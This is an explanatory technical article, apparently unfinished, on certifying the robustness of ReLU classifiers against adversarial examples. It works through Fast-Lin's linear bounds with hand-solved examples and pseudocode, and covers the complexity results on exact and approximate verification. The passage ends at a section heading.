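# Certifying the robustness of ReLU networks with fast linear bounds: Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and CLEVER compared with linear programming, exact solvers and attacks

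## What is being certified, and why only bounds are affordable

Certifying a classifier's robustness means proving that its answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. This is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a neural network misclassifies them. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trace the discovery of these examples in deep image classifiers to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and list later cases in speech recognition, malware detection and reading comprehension.

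Ideally, we would compute the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's classification. This usually takes too much computation for networks of practical size, so much of the work on certification computes provable lower bounds instead. Weng and colleagues introduced two algorithms, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, that produce such bounds for ReLU networks. Per layer, they need about as much computation as the matrix products in an ordinary evaluation.

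### Networks, norms and the minimum distortion

The type in question is the fully connected ReLU network. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Writing $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ and $\phi_0(x)=x$ for the input, hidden layer $k$ computes

$$z^{(k)} = W^{(k)}\phi_{k-1}(x)+b^{(k)}, \qquad \phi_k(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{(k)}\big).$$

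The last layer has weights and biases but no ReLU. It gives one score $f_j(x)$ per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

For an input $x_0$ that the network assigns to class $c$, the margin over another class $j$ is $g(x)=f_c(x)-f_j(x)$. As long as the margin is positive, the network's score for $c$ is higher than its score for $j$.

A norm measures how far an input has moved. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute changes of all coordinates, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. If one pixel rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.4, the change has size 0.7 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 0.5 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.4 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_0$ form a ball. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm this ball is a box, because each pixel can change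 by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others.

The minimum adversarial distortion is then

$$r_0=\min\{\|\delta\|_p : g(x_0+\delta)\le 0\},$$

with a tie counting as a change of class. This is the targeted version, for one named rival. The untargeted distortion allows a change to any other class, and it is simply the smallest of the targeted ones, so a method that handles a single pair of classes is enough: run it once per rival and keep the minimum. It is also enough to be able to answer a yes-or-no question, namely whether the ball of radius $R$ contains an adversarial example. Bisection on $R$ then closes in on $r_0$.

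### Bounds from below and from above

An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.6, then $r_0$ is at most 0.6, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If the search fails, we learn little about $r_0$, because a better search might have succeeded. Weng and colleagues point to several proposed defenses that proved ineffective when researchers tried stronger attacks.

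A certified lower bound comes with a proof that the ball of that radius contains no adversarial example at all, so it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. This is why a guarantee has to come from below. Of course zero is also a valid lower bound, for every network and every correctly classified input, so validity alone is cheap. A useful bound has to be close to $r_0$. When an exact value is missing, the only way to see how close is to set the certificate beside the best attack, since

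$$\text{certified lower bound}\;\le\; r_0\;\le\;\text{size of any adversarial example found}.$$

For a toy classifier of handwritten digits with 20 neurons per layer, Weng and colleagues report an average minimum $\ell_\infty$ distortion of 0.078 over 100 test images. Fast-Lin's lower bound averages 0.031 and the attack's upper bound averages 0.081, so most of the gap between them comes from Fast-Lin. For a network with 1,024 neurons per layer, they could not compute the exact distortion, and the bounds show only that its average lies between 0.031 and 0.129.

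Some methods, such as the CLEVER score, only estimate a lower bound, in CLEVER's case by sampling gradients. The score is not proven to be a lower bound and can exceed $r_0$, so it cannot be used on the left side of that inequality.

### Neurons that stay on, stay off, or switch

A ReLU network is hard to analyze because its neurons switch on and off. Suppose that a neuron's pre-activation $z$ satisfies $l\le z\le u$ for every input in the ball. If $l\ge 0$, the neuron is always on and passes $z$ through unchanged. If $u\le 0$, it is always off and outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is linear throughout the ball, which makes it easy to analyze. If $l<0<u$, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the bounds don't determine whether it is on or off.

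These categories depend on the radius and on how tight the bounds are. As the ball grows, neurons that were always on or always off become unstable. Loose bounds may also label a neuron unstable when it never switches.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$z_1=x_1+x_2+0.5,\qquad z_2=x_1-x_2+0.5,$$

whose margin is

$$g=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)+1.$$

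With only one other class, targeted and untargeted robustness are the same. At $x_0=(0,0)$ both neurons output 0.5 and the margin is 1. We want to know how far the input can move from $x_0$, in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, before the margin reaches zero.

ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so its output never changes faster than its input. The two neurons' outputs can therefore differ by at most $|z_1-z_2|=2|x_2|$, which gives

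$$g\ge 1-2|x_2|.$$

Every input with $|x_2|<0.5$ has a positive margin. At $(0,-0.5)$ we have $z_1=0$ and $z_2=1$, so $g=0$. Hence $r_0=0.5$. The same argument gives 0.5 in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms, because the smallest change moves $x_2$ alone. An attack that found $(0,-0.6)$, where the margin is $-0.1$, would give the upper bound 0.6.

That derivation relied on noticing something about this particular network. The simplest mechanical alternative is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for each neuron and then combines the ranges. In a box of radius $\epsilon$ both pre-activations lie in $[0.5-2\epsilon,\ 0.5+2\epsilon]$. For $\epsilon\le 0.25$ the lower end is not negative, so the ReLUs leave these ranges alone, and the worst combination is the smallest first neuron with the largest second one:

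$$g\ge(0.5-2\epsilon)-(0.5+2\epsilon)+1=1-4\epsilon.$$

This is positive only for $\epsilon<0.25$. Interval arithmetic certifies 0.25, half the true radius.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | Range of $z_1$ and of $z_2$ | Both neurons | Interval bound on $g$ | True minimum of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | [0.3, 0.7] | always on | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | [0.1, 0.9] | always on | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | [0, 1] | always on | 0 | 0.5 |
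| 0.4 | [−0.3, 1.3] | unstable | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, 1.5] | unstable | −0.5 | 0 |

Up to radius 0.25 neither neuron can switch, so the network is linear there, with $g=1+2x_2$, and the loss comes from bounding the neurons separately rather than from the ReLUs. Minimizing $z_1$ requires $x_1=-\epsilon$, while maximizing $z_2$ requires $x_1=+\epsilon$, and no single input does both. A method that kept track of how each neuron depends on the inputs would lose nothing up to 0.25 and would need to approximate only beyond that radius, where both neurons become unstable.

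### The cost of the exact radius

With two unstable neurons there are four on/off patterns. Under any one pattern the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin means solving a linear program, that is, minimizing a linear function under linear constraints, which efficient algorithms can do. One could solve all four programs and take the smallest result. But with $k$ unstable neurons there are up to $2^k$ patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for $k=300$.

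Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that any algorithm can always avoid the enumeration. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short witness checkable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. It is also NP-complete if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex*, which introduced an exact solver of that name, that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in both halves of the argument and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, so the result stands.

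Katz and colleagues used the offending input itself as the witness for membership in NP, but did not show that such an input always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof by using the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as the witness and finding the input with a linear program.

The hardness half is a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or the other". Katz and colleagues' version needed a small group of neurons to force every input close to 0 or 1, and that group also let intermediate values through. One of Sälzer and Lange's corrected constructions needs only a single hidden layer. For a formula with $n$ variables it computes

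$$y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12-x_i\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)\Big]-\sum_{\text{clauses}}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(\text{sum of the clause's three terms})\big),$$

where a variable contributes the term $x_i$ if it appears plainly and $1-x_i$ if it appears negated. The first bracket equals $|x_i-\tfrac12|$. For inputs between 0 and 1 it is at most one half, and it reaches one half only at 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts a penalty for every clause in which no term is true. So $y$ can reach $n/2$ only at an input that spells out a satisfying assignment.

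This is already a robustness question as defined above. The inputs between 0 and 1 form an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around the point with every coordinate equal to one half. At that point $y=0$, because the three terms of every clause add up to 1.5 and no penalty applies. If the margin is $g=n/2-y$, it equals $n/2$ at the center and falls to zero somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether $r_0\le 0.5$ for this network therefore decides 3-SAT.

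Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether an adversarial example exists. A certifier must decide whether every input in the region is safe, which is coNP-complete, as *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) explains for ReLU networks only four neurons wide. The difference matters in practice because an adversarial example is a short proof that the region is unsafe, while most complexity theorists expect that there is no short proof of safety in general.

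### No guaranteed approximation either

An approximate answer might be enough. Suppose a fast algorithm returned a certified lower bound $r$ and guaranteed that $r_0\le\alpha r$ for some known ratio $\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, for example, the certificate would determine the true radius $r_0$ to within a factor of two, and we could judge how tight the bound was without running an attack. Many hard problems have approximation algorithms with this kind of guarantee.

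Weng and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum $\ell_1$ distortion of a ReLU network with $n$ neurons within a ratio of $(1-o(1))\ln n$. Here P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For $n=10{,}000$, the logarithm is about 9. The result applies to both lower and upper bounds, because multiplying a lower bound by its guaranteed ratio gives an upper bound with the same ratio.

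The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that every element belongs to at least one chosen set. Earlier work showed that even approximating the smallest cover of $n$ elements within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ is NP-hard. Weng and colleagues turn a set-cover problem with $d$ sets into a network as follows.

1. Each set $j$ gets an input $u_j$, which is 0 at the starting point. Raising it to 1 stands for choosing the set.
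2. A threshold built from two ReLUs turns $u_j$ into a value $t_j$ that is positive only if $u_j>1-1/d$. Raising an input halfway gains nothing.
3. Each element $i$ gets a hidden neuron $v_i$, the maximum of $t_j$ over the sets that contain $i$. It is positive only if some chosen set covers the element.
4. The output is the minimum of all the $v_i$, so it turns positive only when every element has a chosen set that covers it.

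The class changes when the output rises above zero. An output of exactly zero counts as unchanged here, unlike the ties above. With elements 1, 2, 3 and sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, choosing only the first set leaves element 3 uncovered, and the output stays at $-1/3$. Choosing the first two sets raises the output to $+1/3$, which changes the class at an $\ell_1$ distance of 2 from the starting point.

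The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the inputs, so it counts the chosen sets. If the smallest cover has $t$ sets, an adversarial example has to push at least $t$ inputs above $1-1/d$, and pushing them just above it is enough. The threshold distortion is therefore $t(1-1/d)$, which is nearly $t$ when there are many sets. Approximating this distortion well would also approximate the size of the smallest cover well, which the earlier result rules out.

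The theorem covers only the $\ell_1$ norm because its proof uses that norm to count the inputs raised to 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, raising every input to 1 gives the same distance as raising one, so the distance no longer depends on the count. Exact computation is still hard in that norm, by the 3-SAT argument, but this construction gives no inapproximability ratio for it.

The factor in front of the logarithm may also have to be smaller than 1 if $n$ counts every neuron in the network. In the proof, $n$ is the number of elements, but the network also needs neurons for the thresholds, the maxima and the minimum. The growth is still logarithmic as long as the number of sets is at most polynomial in the number of elements.

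### What this implies for trained networks

Both results concern the worst case and depend on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. The proofs use networks whose weights were constructed to encode logical puzzles, not trained, and the theorems don't imply that training tends to produce similar networks. More generally, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

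Early work on verification gave evidence for this. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 300-ReLU networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because their search could ignore or discard many of the neurons. But Weng and colleagues note that checking one data point on a network of that size could take hours, and that for digit classifiers the same solver was feasible only below about 100 neurons.

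Some restrictions on the network make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for networks one neuron wide. Neither restriction describes a network that anyone would want to deploy. But neurons that are always on or always off in the ball behave linearly and do not count toward the ReLU limit, so a large network with few unstable neurons can be easy to verify exactly. Restrictions that sound more realistic do not help. The problem is still hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and for deeper networks whose weights and biases all come from three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

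*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, added to every weight and bias. It proves that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every network, even with one hidden layer. The difficulty therefore does not always depend on coefficients lining up exactly. Something like that dependence explains why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice despite its bad worst case. The proof uses formulas in which either all clauses can hold together or every assignment breaks at least a tenth of them. The network's largest output differs between the two cases by an amount proportional to the number of clauses, and noise at this level is too weak to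 close the gap.

That removes one explanation of why trained networks might be easy, but it does not show that they are hard, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that it does. How hard a given trained network is must be determined empirically.

If P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a verifier that is both exact and fast on every network. Designers have to give up exactness or speed, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the same choice eight years after Fast-Lin. A complete verifier always settles the question eventually, but the time it needs may grow exponentially. An incomplete verifier, such as Fast-Lin, replaces the network with something easier to bound and runs in polynomial time, but sometimes returns "unknown". Under the same assumption, the set-cover theorem shows that no such method can guarantee a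 result within a constant factor of $r_0$ in the $\ell_1$ norm on every network. A method may still come close on a particular network, but this has to be measured.

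## Computing a certificate with Fast-Lin

For a given radius $\epsilon$, Fast-Lin computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If that bound is positive, $\epsilon$ is a certified lower bound on $r_0$. The only kind of approximation Fast-Lin makes is to replace the ReLU of every unstable neuron with two straight lines. The rest is algebra with linear functions, repeated for each layer and then for different radii.

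### Two parallel lines around a ReLU

Take an unstable neuron, so that $l<0<u$. Between $l$ and $u$ the graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1 to the point $(u,u)$. The graph is convex, so it lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$. That line has slope

$$d=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

and equation $d(z-l)$. For the line underneath, Weng and colleagues use the parallel through the origin, $dz$. It stays below the ReLU because $d$ lies between 0 and 1. For positive $z$ we have $dz\le z$, and for negative $z$ the line is negative while the ReLU is zero. Together,

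$$dz\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;d(z-l)\qquad\text{for } l\le z\le u.$$

The vertical distance between the two lines is the same everywhere:

$$h=-dl=\frac{u\,|l|}{u+|l|}.$$

This gap is smaller than both $u$ and $|l|$, so a neuron whose interval barely crosses zero adds little slack. For a fixed width $u-l$, the gap is largest when the interval is symmetric around zero, where it equals a quarter of the width. For example, with $l=-0.3$ and $u=1.3$, the slope is 0.8125 and the gap is about 0.244.

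Fast-Lin represents stable neurons exactly, using slope 1 for neurons that are always on and slope 0 for neurons that are always off. The bounds for unstable neurons approach these exact cases continuously, since the gap $h$ shrinks to zero as either $l$ or $u$ approaches zero.

The upper line is the tightest possible, because any line that lies on or above the ReLU at both ends of the interval also lies on or above the line joining those ends. The lower line can vary. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, point out that $az$ is a valid lower line for every slope $a$ from 0 to 1. Their method, CROWN, picks $a$ separately for each neuron and contains Fast-Lin as the special case $a=d$. Verifiers still use the same upper line. For example, *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*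 (2026) pairs it with a lower slope chosen by a fixed heuristic. Choosing $a=d$ makes Fast-Lin faster, for reasons that appear in the multi-layer case.

### Choosing a line by the sign of the weight

Suppose the network has one hidden layer, and write its margin as

$$g(x)=\sum_r w_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_r)+b.$$

To bound $g$ from below, we have to replace every term with something that is no larger. If $w_r$ is positive, that means using the lower line. If $w_r$ is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, so we need the upper line. The result is

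$$g(x)\;\ge\;\sum_r w_r d_r z_r\;-\!\!\sum_{\substack{r\text{ unstable}\\ w_r<0}}\!\! w_r d_r l_r\;+\;b.$$

The middle sum comes from the upper lines, which lower the bound by $|w_r|h_r$ for each unstable neuron with a negative weight. Unstable neurons with positive weights add no such constant, because their line passes through the origin, but they still loosen the bound wherever $dz$ lies below the ReLU.

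Every $z_r$ is a linear function of the input, so the right-hand side is too. Exchanging the two lines gives an upper bound on $g$.

### Substituting back through several layers

In a deeper network, the $z_r$ in the last hidden layer are not linear in the input, because they are weighted sums of ReLUs from the layer before. We started from a sum of the same form with different weights, so we can repeat the step. We collect the coefficient of each ReLU, choose a line by the coefficient's sign, substitute the line for the ReLU, and continue until only the input is left.

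The sign of this accumulated coefficient is what matters, because a neuron with a positive weight into the next layer can still lower the margin if the neuron it feeds into lowers it.

Weng and colleagues keep track of the substitutions with four families of matrices. For a network with $m$ layers of weights:

- $D^{(k)}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of layer $k$, which are 1 for always-on neurons, 0 for always-off neurons and $u/(u-l)$ for unstable ones. $D^{(0)}$ is the identity matrix.
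- $A^{(k)}$ holds the accumulated coefficients. Its entry in row $j$ and column $r$ is the coefficient of $z_r^{(k)}$ in the bounds on output $j$. The recursion starts from $A^{(m-1)}=W^{(m)}D^{(m-1)}$ and continues with $A^{(k-1)}=A^{(k)}W^{(k)}D^{(k-1)}$.
- $T^{(k)}$ records the shifts for the upper bound. Its entry for neuron $r$ and output $j$ is $l_r^{(k)}$ if the neuron is unstable and $A^{(k)}_{j,r}>0$, and zero otherwise.
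- $H^{(k)}$ does the same for the lower bound, with $l_r^{(k)}$ wherever the neuron is unstable and $A^{(k)}_{j,r}<0$.

The last matrix in the recursion, $A^{(0)}$, multiplies the input itself. Their theorem then says that for every $x$ in the ball, output $j$ lies between the two linear functions

$$f_j^L(x)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}\,x+b_j^{(m)}+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\big(b^{(k)}-H^{(k)}_{:,j}\big),$$

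$$f_j^U(x)=A^{(0)}_{j,:}\,x+b_j^{(m)}+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\big(b^{(k)}-T^{(k)}_{:,j}\big).$$

The proof follows the construction, from the last hidden layer back to the input. Replacing each layer gives a function that is nowhere larger than the previous one, so the final function is nowhere larger than the true output. The proof needs every $l$ and $u$ to be valid throughout the ball. If a single neuron can leave its interval, its two lines no longer enclose the ReLU and the proof fails.

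*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a greedy way of bounding the relaxed problem, since it combines bounds one layer at a time instead of optimizing over all layers together. The paper groups two other verifiers, DeepZ and Neurify, with Fast-Lin because they also use a lower line with the same slope as the upper one.

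### Why the slopes are equal

The formulas for $f_j^L$ and $f_j^U$ share every $A^{(k)}$ and differ only in their constants, because the two lines bounding each ReLU have the same slope. The coefficient passed back to the previous layer therefore doesn't depend on which line we choose. The same diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ also works for all outputs, even when a neuron raises one class's output and lowers another's.

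If a neuron's two bounding lines had different slopes, the choice of line would change the coefficients, which would in turn affect the choices in earlier layers. The lower and upper bounds would then need separate matrices. CROWN therefore keeps two, and *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) runs its back-substitution twice for each hidden neuron, once per bound, while Fast-Lin runs it once.

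Equal slopes also give a simple expression for how far apart the two functions are. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$f_j^U(x)-f_j^L(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\;\sum_{r\text{ unstable}}\big|A^{(k)}_{j,r}\big|\,\big|l^{(k)}_r\big|,$$

which is the same at every input $x$. If this sum is large, the bounds are far apart even at the center of the ball, where we could find the output exactly by running the network.

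### The worst input in the ball

What remains is to minimize a linear function over a ball, which takes no search. Write the input as $x_0+\delta$ and let $a$ be the row of $A^{(0)}$ that belongs to the output. The term that depends on $\delta$ is $a\cdot\delta$, and its smallest value is $-\epsilon\|a\|_q$, where $q$ satisfies $1/p+1/q=1$. The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. In the three usual cases:

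| Ball | Worst change to the input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | every coordinate moves by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient | $\epsilon\sum_i\lvert a_i\rvert$ |
| $\ell_2$ | the input moves a distance $\epsilon$ directly against $a$ | $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}$ |
| $\ell_1$ | the whole change goes to the coordinate with the largest coefficient | $\epsilon\max_i\lvert a_i\rvert$ |

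The lower bound on output $j$ over the whole ball is therefore

$$\gamma_j^L=A^{(0)}_{j,:}\,x_0-\epsilon\,\big\|A^{(0)}_{j,:}\big\|_q+b_j^{(m)}+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}A^{(k)}_{j,:}\big(b^{(k)}-H^{(k)}_{:,j}\big),$$

and the upper bound $\gamma_j^U$ has $+\epsilon$ in place of $-\epsilon$ and $T$ in place of $H$.

A similar formula works for a box with unequal sides, which arises when pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The minimum occurs when each input with a positive coefficient is at the lower end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the upper end. The certificate is still valid without the pixel limits, because the full ball contains every permitted input, but the certified radius may be smaller than necessary.

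### Finding the intervals of the hidden neurons

The slopes depend on $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron, and so far we have assumed that we know them. The same procedure supplies them, starting from the input. The first layer's pre-activations are linear in the input, so the closed form gives their exact ranges over the ball:

$$W^{(1)}_{r,:}\,x_0+b^{(1)}_r\;\pm\;\epsilon\,\big\|W^{(1)}_{r,:}\big\|_q.$$

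These ranges determine $D^{(1)}$. We then treat the second layer's pre-activations as the outputs of a two-layer network and substitute back to the input. The resulting bounds $\gamma^L$ and $\gamma^U$ serve as the second layer's $l$ and $u$, which determine $D^{(2)}$, and we bound the third layer in the same way. Each layer's intervals are valid because those of the earlier layers are, which completes the proof of the theorem.

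Fast-Lin goes back to the input to compute each layer's range, so contributions that depend on the same pixel can cancel before it takes the worst case. Computing each range directly from the ranges of the layer before, as interval arithmetic does, would take less computation but lose these cancellations.

### The two-neuron network

The network from the previous section shows this cancellation. Its hidden neurons are $z_1=x_1+x_2+0.5$ and $z_2=x_1-x_2+0.5$, and its margin is $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)+1$. We want to certify an $\ell_\infty$ radius around $(0,0)$, where the true radius is 0.5.

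As before, both neurons range over $[0.5-2\epsilon,\;0.5+2\epsilon]$ and are always on up to $\epsilon=0.25$. Up to that radius their slopes are 1 and the coefficients on the inputs are

$$A^{(0)}=(1,-1)\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=(0,\,2).$$

The dependence on $x_1$ has vanished. The bound is $1-2\epsilon$, which is exact, whereas interval arithmetic gave $1-4\epsilon$.

Now take $\epsilon=0.4$, where both neurons are unstable.

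1. The intervals are $l=-0.3$ and $u=1.3$ for both, so both slopes are $d=1.3/1.6=0.8125$.
2. The first neuron has weight $+1$ in the margin, so it gets the lower line, $0.8125\,z_1$. The second has weight $-1$ and gets the upper line, $0.8125\,(z_2+0.3)$.
3. Substituting both gives
$$g\ge 0.8125\,(z_1-z_2)-0.24375+1=1.625\,x_2+0.75625.$$
4. In the $\ell_\infty$ ball the worst case is $x_2=-0.4$, which costs 0.65. The bound is 0.10625.

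The bound is positive, so no input within 0.4 of the origin changes the class. At $\epsilon=0.45$ the same steps give a bound of $-0.011$, which doesn't establish whether any input within that distance changes the class.

For this network we can even write the bound as a formula. Above $\epsilon=0.25$ it is

$$1+\frac{0.5+2\epsilon}{4\epsilon}\,(0.5-4\epsilon)=0.75-2\epsilon+\frac{1}{16\epsilon},$$

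which reaches zero at $\epsilon=(3+\sqrt{17})/16\approx 0.445$. Fast-Lin thus certifies 89% of the true radius, compared with 50% for interval arithmetic.

| Radius $\epsilon$ | $l$, $u$ | Slope $d$ | Interval bound on $g$ | Fast-Lin bound on $g$ | True minimum of $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.1, 1.1 | 0.917 | −0.1 | 0.358 | 0.4 |
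| 0.4 | −0.3, 1.3 | 0.8125 | −0.3 | 0.106 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.4, 1.4 | 0.778 | −0.4 | −0.011 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0 |

The certified radius also depends on the norm, although $r_0$ is 0.5 in all three norms. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the neurons range over $0.5\pm\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, which is narrower than in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the certified radius rises to about 0.485. In the $\ell_1$ norm, they range over $0.5\pm\epsilon$ and stay on until the radius reaches 0.5, so Fast-Lin finds the exact answer.

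### Bounding the difference of two scores

One could also certify the prediction by checking that a lower bound on the predicted class's score exceeds an upper bound on the rival's. This is valid but weaker, because it allows the two scores to reach their worst values at different inputs.

In the example, let the two scores be $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)+1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the lower bound on the first is $1-0.8125\times 0.3\approx 0.756$, and the upper bound on the second is 1.3. The difference is about $-0.544$, although we have just seen that the margin stays above 0.1. With separate bounds, Fast-Lin can certify a radius of at most 0.25 here. At 0.4 its bound is looser than the $-0.3$ from interval arithmetic, because its lower line dips below zero, while interval arithmetic gives the ReLU's output a lower bound of zero.

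Weng and colleagues therefore replace the last layer with a single row of weights, the predicted class's row minus the rival's, and subtract the biases in the same way. The network's output is then the margin. With the same hidden intervals, bounding the margin directly is never weaker than bounding the two scores separately. If $a_c$ and $a_j$ are the two rows of $A^{(0)}$, separate bounds subtract $\epsilon(\|a_c\|_q+\|a_j\|_q)$ from the lower bound on the margin, while the joint bound subtracts $\epsilon\|a_c-a_j\|_q$, which is at most as large by the triangle inequality. The constants from the unstable neurons obey a similar inequality, since the contributions of a neuron that raises both scores partly cancel.

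### Searching for the largest radius

The formula for $\gamma^L$ looks linear in $\epsilon$, but we can't simply solve it for the radius at which it reaches zero. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the slopes and shifts depend on $l$ and $u$, which themselves change with $\epsilon$. Fast-Lin instead tests one radius at a time and bisects. In outline:

```text
function bounds(k, eps):              # ranges of layer k over the ball
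    A = W[k];  low = b[k];  high = b[k]
    for i = k-1 down to 1:
        d = slopes of layer i         # 1, 0 or u/(u-l)
        A = A with column r multiplied by d[r]
        s = -l[i] for unstable neurons, 0 for the others
        low  = low  + A b[i] + min(A, 0) s
        high = high + A b[i] + max(A, 0) s
        A = A W[i]
    loss = eps * (q-norm of each row of A)
    return A x0 + low - loss,  A x0 + high + loss

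function passes(eps):                 # last layer = class c minus class j
    for k = 1 to m-1:
        l[k], u[k] = bounds(k, eps)
    lower, upper = bounds(m, eps)
    return lower > 0

best = 0;  top = size of a known adversarial example
repeat 15 times:
    eps = (best + top) / 2
    if passes(eps): best = eps   else: top = eps
return best
```

Here `min(A, 0)` and `max(A, 0)` act on each entry separately. The loop in Weng and colleagues' pseudocode leaves out the update of $A^{(0)}$, which their definition includes.

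Weng and colleagues start the search from a chosen radius and move up or down for at most 15 iterations, although the size of an adversarial example would be a natural upper limit. For untargeted robustness, a radius passes only if the margin over every rival class is positive. The hidden intervals are the same for all rivals, so extra rivals only add rows to the last layer.

Bisection normally relies on there being a single crossing point, with every radius below it passing and every radius above it failing. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, whose procedure yields the same layerwise bounds, state that the certificate is monotone in $\epsilon$. With these slopes, that isn't always true. Consider a network with one input and the margin

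$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)+0.05,$$

which is at least 0.05 everywhere, so no adversarial example exists at any distance. Starting from $x_0=0$, a radius of 1 gives the two neurons slopes of 0.25 and 0.75. The bounding function is $0.1125-0.125x$, which falls to $-0.0125$ at $x=1$, and the test fails. At radius 1.5 the slopes are 1/3 and 2/3. The dependence on $x$ cancels, the bound is 0.05, and the test passes.

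The result is still valid, because each test is a proof for its own ball regardless of what happens at other radii. Any $\epsilon$ that passes is certified, and so is every smaller radius, so a pass above 1 certifies the ball of radius 1 even though the test failed there. The only risk is that bisection misses a larger radius that would pass. In this example, the test fails between about 0.655 and 1.145, then passes again up to about 1.654. A search that tries 1 first will move down and settle near 0.655. If the result matters, a few larger radii are worth testing too.

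### What the computation costs

Most of the computation goes into forming $A^{(0)}$, which Weng and colleagues compare to forward propagation. The comparison holds for a whole batch of inputs. Passing a single input through a layer with $n$ neurons on each side takes about $n^2$ multiplications. Bounding all $n$ neurons of a hidden layer requires multiplying $n\times n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ multiplications, as many as passing $n$ inputs through the layer.

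The substitution for layer $k$ goes through all earlier layers, so it takes $k-1$ of these products. Over $m$ layers the total grows as $m^2n^3$, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. In a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, testing one radius requires 15 such products, each with more than a billion multiplications. The final bound on the margin adds little computation because it involves only one row per rival class.

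Fast-Lin runs in polynomial time, and all of its computation is matrix multiplication, for which computers have highly optimized routines. It doesn't solve a linear program or enumerate on/off patterns. But its running time grows cubically with width, which matters for large networks. Wong and Kolter's procedure involves an additional pass for every unstable neuron, which they call "the poorest-scaling aspect of our approach."

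### Where the bound loses accuracy

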